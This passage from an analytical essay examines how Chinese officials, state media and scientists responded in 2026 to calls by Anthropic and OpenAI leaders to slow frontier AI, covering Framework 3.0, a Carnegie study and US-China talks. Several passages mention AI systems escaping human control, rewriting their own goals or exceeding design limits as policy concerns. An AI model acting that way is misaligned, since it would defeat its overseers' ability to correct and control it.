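National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) raises a different concern. Its preface, on the past year's advances, especially in agents, says that AI has begun to show a self-accelerating trend, in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the speed and direction of the technology will exceed people's ability to foresee and control it.

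The framework uses the Chinese term for "recursive self-improvement", the process at the centre of Western fears. This is more specific than the *Qiushi* essay that followed in November, where readers could argue over whether it meant an explosion or only a burst. The framework was drafted under the CAC's guidance, with research institutes and companies, according to Xinhua's release notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). A separate CAC-linked report, described by Samm Sacks, went further that month and discussed a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence.

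These documents make it hard to argue that Chinese regulators regard loss of control as an American invention. But the framework also calls promoting AI innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). Under that heading, it recommends grading risks, testing systems and letting companies try out new products under supervision in regulatory sandboxes, all of which are ways to continue developing AI with fewer accidents.

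The framework is also voluntary. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, discussed it in a state television interview reprinted by 杭州网 as *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). He agreed with the interviewer that it was guidance, not binding law, but said regulators can use it as a yardstick to assess companies. He said the main change was the attention to agents, because their online actions can now affect the physical world.

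Thorbecke thinks the English version shows that the drafters were aiming at Western readers. The translation is weak evidence, since earlier versions were also translated into English and the warning about self-acceleration appears in the Chinese preface too. State media's domestic coverage of the framework supports her suspicion better. CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), an explainer from the national radio broadcaster, covers contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and spot checks by regulators, but leaves out loss of control. Chinese officials may have wanted foreigners to notice the warning more than they wanted their own public to, or the broadcaster may have chosen the parts that affect Chinese companies now.

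### Scepticism rather than rejection

Sheehan and Zhuang published their Carnegie study on 19 November. They examined official statements, state media editorials and coverage in China's technology and business press, and talked to people who work on AI policy in China. They found a much wider range of views than the foreign ministry's remarks suggested.

State media were the most hostile. The technology and business press was mostly factual, and tracked which American executives supported a slowdown and how the camps differed. Many Chinese commentators were sceptical, some about Amodei's motives and others about whether a slowdown was feasible. Some influential members of the policy community told Sheehan and Zhuang that they were increasingly concerned about frontier risks and interested in pacing as one possible response. Sheehan and Zhuang stress that the wider community was "in no way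 embracing pacing", and compare its scepticism to the reaction in the United States.

The distinction between scepticism and rejection matters because a sceptic can say what would change his mind. Someone who doubts that a slowdown is feasible might reconsider if engineers found a way to verify one, while someone who distrusts Amodei might want to see Anthropic slow down first. The DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu seems closer to the latter, judging by the distrust of Anthropic in the blog post that Zhang translated.

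The private conversations are the most interesting part of the study and the hardest to check. Chinese experts who agree to talk to a Washington think tank about AI safety are probably more open to the subject than their colleagues. "Interest in pacing" is also vague, since a Chinese adviser could be interested in pacing for American companies without intending to recommend it in China.

### What the scientists said in Hong Kong

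By early December Amodei and Altman had each published another essay saying that his company had slowed internal development in recent months. Altman said this had put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. Amodei now also wanted a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement.

On 2 December, several senior Chinese experts responded at a forum in Hong Kong organised by three universities, including Tsinghua. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) draws on the *South China Morning Post* for their remarks. The title makes the common mistake of calling a few scientists and policy scholars "Chinese leaders". The experts' positions were also more varied than "reject" suggests.

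Gao Wen, who told the forum that "development is paramount", also said he would accept restrictions on systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, wanted evidence and market forces, not powerful people with vested interests, to set the pace. He said that AI was an engineering system built by humans and that civil aviation had kept innovating under strict safety rules. He also asked for mandatory reporting of AI incidents. Xue Lan, who moderated, warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

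These remarks fit the sincere reading fairly well. Eleven weeks after the foreign ministry's response, Xue was still describing how people could lose control of AI, and Gao had named a limit. Gao's limit is also consistent with his earlier work, since he co-authored a 2021 paper on AGI risk that raised concerns about systems acting on an uncontrollable will of their own.

But the state-signal reading fits too. Gao's phrase about development closely resembles the "first priority" in Framework 3.0, and Gong's remark about vested interests repeats, more politely, what *Global Times* had been saying since September. Gao and Gong may still have reached these opinions independently. Gao has thought for years that AGI is distant, and anyone who believes that has little reason to slow down now.

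If officials had arranged for the scientists to answer Amodei, they would probably have publicised the answer. Xinhua's report on the forum quotes university leaders and Hong Kong's justice secretary but doesn't mention the slowdown dispute. This is slight evidence that officials didn't arrange the answer, because the reporter may have covered only the opening speeches.

Kanchwala quotes neither Yao nor Zeng, whose reactions would be a harder test. Yao signed the 2025 call to halt work on superintelligence, and Zeng told the Sanders panel in April that he supported a stop. If either had come out against a slowdown after the foreign ministry spoke, that would have been strong evidence for the state-signal reading. Gao had never asked for a slowdown, so he did not change his position when he opposed one in December.

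### Control and speed

Lee's article for the Special Competitive Studies Project, published two months before the Carnegie study, is less hopeful. In her view, Americans argue about safety against speed, meaning how fast AI should advance compared with our ability to test and secure it, while the main tension in China is between control and speed. The Party wants AI throughout the economy as fast as possible, as long as it does not weaken the Party's control of information, data and social order.

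Lee roughly associates control with the Ministry of State Security and the CAC, and speed with the economic planning agency and the industry ministry, which help run the "AI+" programme. The programme aims for more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Lee thinks the smaller group concerned with frontier risks has much less power than either camp. It includes Shanghai AI Lab, some academics and, to a degree, the science ministry. She also sees little sign that China's armed forces want restraint.

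Lee's main evidence is Chen's essay, which supports her well on the security ministry's priorities but is weaker support for a claim about the whole government. Framework 3.0 fits her scheme awkwardly, because the CAC, which she places with the controllers, also supervises the committee that wrote the passage on self-improving AI. Lee admits that the camps overlap. The scientists who fear loss of control may therefore have more influence than she allows, if officials who want control find their arguments useful. But those scientists might not like the result, since it is unclear, as Lee notes, whose control Xi means by "human control".

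Her account also leaves room for a slowdown she does not discuss. The AI+ targets are about adoption, and a country could put today's models into every factory while delaying the next generation. Amodei's proposal was about the next generation, so it would conflict more directly with the ambitions of companies like DeepSeek than with the government's adoption targets. But officials who want rapid adoption probably also want better models to adopt, so this is only a possible opening for negotiators.

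Sheehan and Zhuang, writing for Carnegie, asked what experts think, while Lee asked which institutions have power, so they are mostly describing different people. Both accounts could be right, in which case China has a number of open-minded experts whom officials can ignore. The practical disagreement is over how much the experts' views matter. The principle "always under human control" moved from an expert committee to Xi in about two years, which suggests that those views sometimes matter a good deal. But that principle required nobody to give anything up, and a recommendation to slow down would meet far more resistance.

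### The meetings in Washington and Shenzhen

Xi visited Washington in late September, less than two weeks after the foreign ministry's remarks. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for the two governments to report incidents to each other. The next meeting was due by November, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Neither government agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

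"Super intelligence" in the dialogue's name was Trump's new term for AI in general, so the two governments had not agreed to discuss machines far smarter than people. Stan writes that Trump and Xi agreed on the term. China's foreign ministry was more guarded, saying it "respects" Trump's choice and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

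Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. As jacquesthibs notes, China's record of the meeting is short and adds little, so foreigners rely mainly on the American account of what Xi accepted. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on AI at the summit, and in early December the status of the dialogue was unclear.

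Agreeing to talk is weak evidence of a government's motives, because it would do so whether it feared AI, wanted to look responsible or hoped to learn what the Americans were building. The incident channel could be better evidence if both sides used it. Thorbecke is doubtful about the channel, because it would work only after something had gone wrong, and because China declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the spy-balloon dispute of 2023. In Hong Kong, Gong suggested that the two countries first agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

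The September agreement shows that the ministry's harsh words were a poor guide to what the government would do next. Anyone who concluded on 14 September that China had ruled out cooperation on AI risk was proved wrong within two weeks.

### Why the rejection settles so little

Amodei's essay combined a slowdown with measures to keep China behind, and almost any Chinese government would have rejected that combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government afraid of losing control of AI would reject it 90 percent of the time, and an unafraid one 95 percent of the time. After a rejection, an observer who had put the chance that China's government is afraid at 50 percent should lower that estimate to about 49 percent.

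Amodei could not easily have left the chip controls out, since he thought America could slow down only as far as its lead allowed. The controls made his plan defensible in Washington but unacceptable in Beijing. So the claim that "China won't slow down", one step in the argument that Thompson often heard, is still mostly untested. The episode supports the narrower claim that China will not slow down under a plan that also tightens restrictions on its chips.

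Observers have also explained Chinese reluctance in opposite ways. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?* (2026) suggested in July that China was unlikely to slow down because it had almost caught up, citing a Stanford index that put the best American model only 2.7 percent ahead. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu of Huawei and others think Chinese developers are too far behind to feel the risks. If China would refuse in either case, observers can infer little from its refusal about its position or its fears.

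Framework 3.0 has the opposite limitation. It is good evidence that regulators take loss of control seriously, but a government can do that and still accept the risk, as the American government was doing that autumn.

A more informative test may come from inside China. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Liang Wenfeng wants DeepSeek's models to help build their successors. Gao has said that restrictions should apply to systems that could rewrite their own goals, and Xue has said that a developer may not know when a model is about to cross a limit. If either of them publicly asked Chinese regulators to restrict these projects, he would oppose powerful companies at home without slowing down the Americans.
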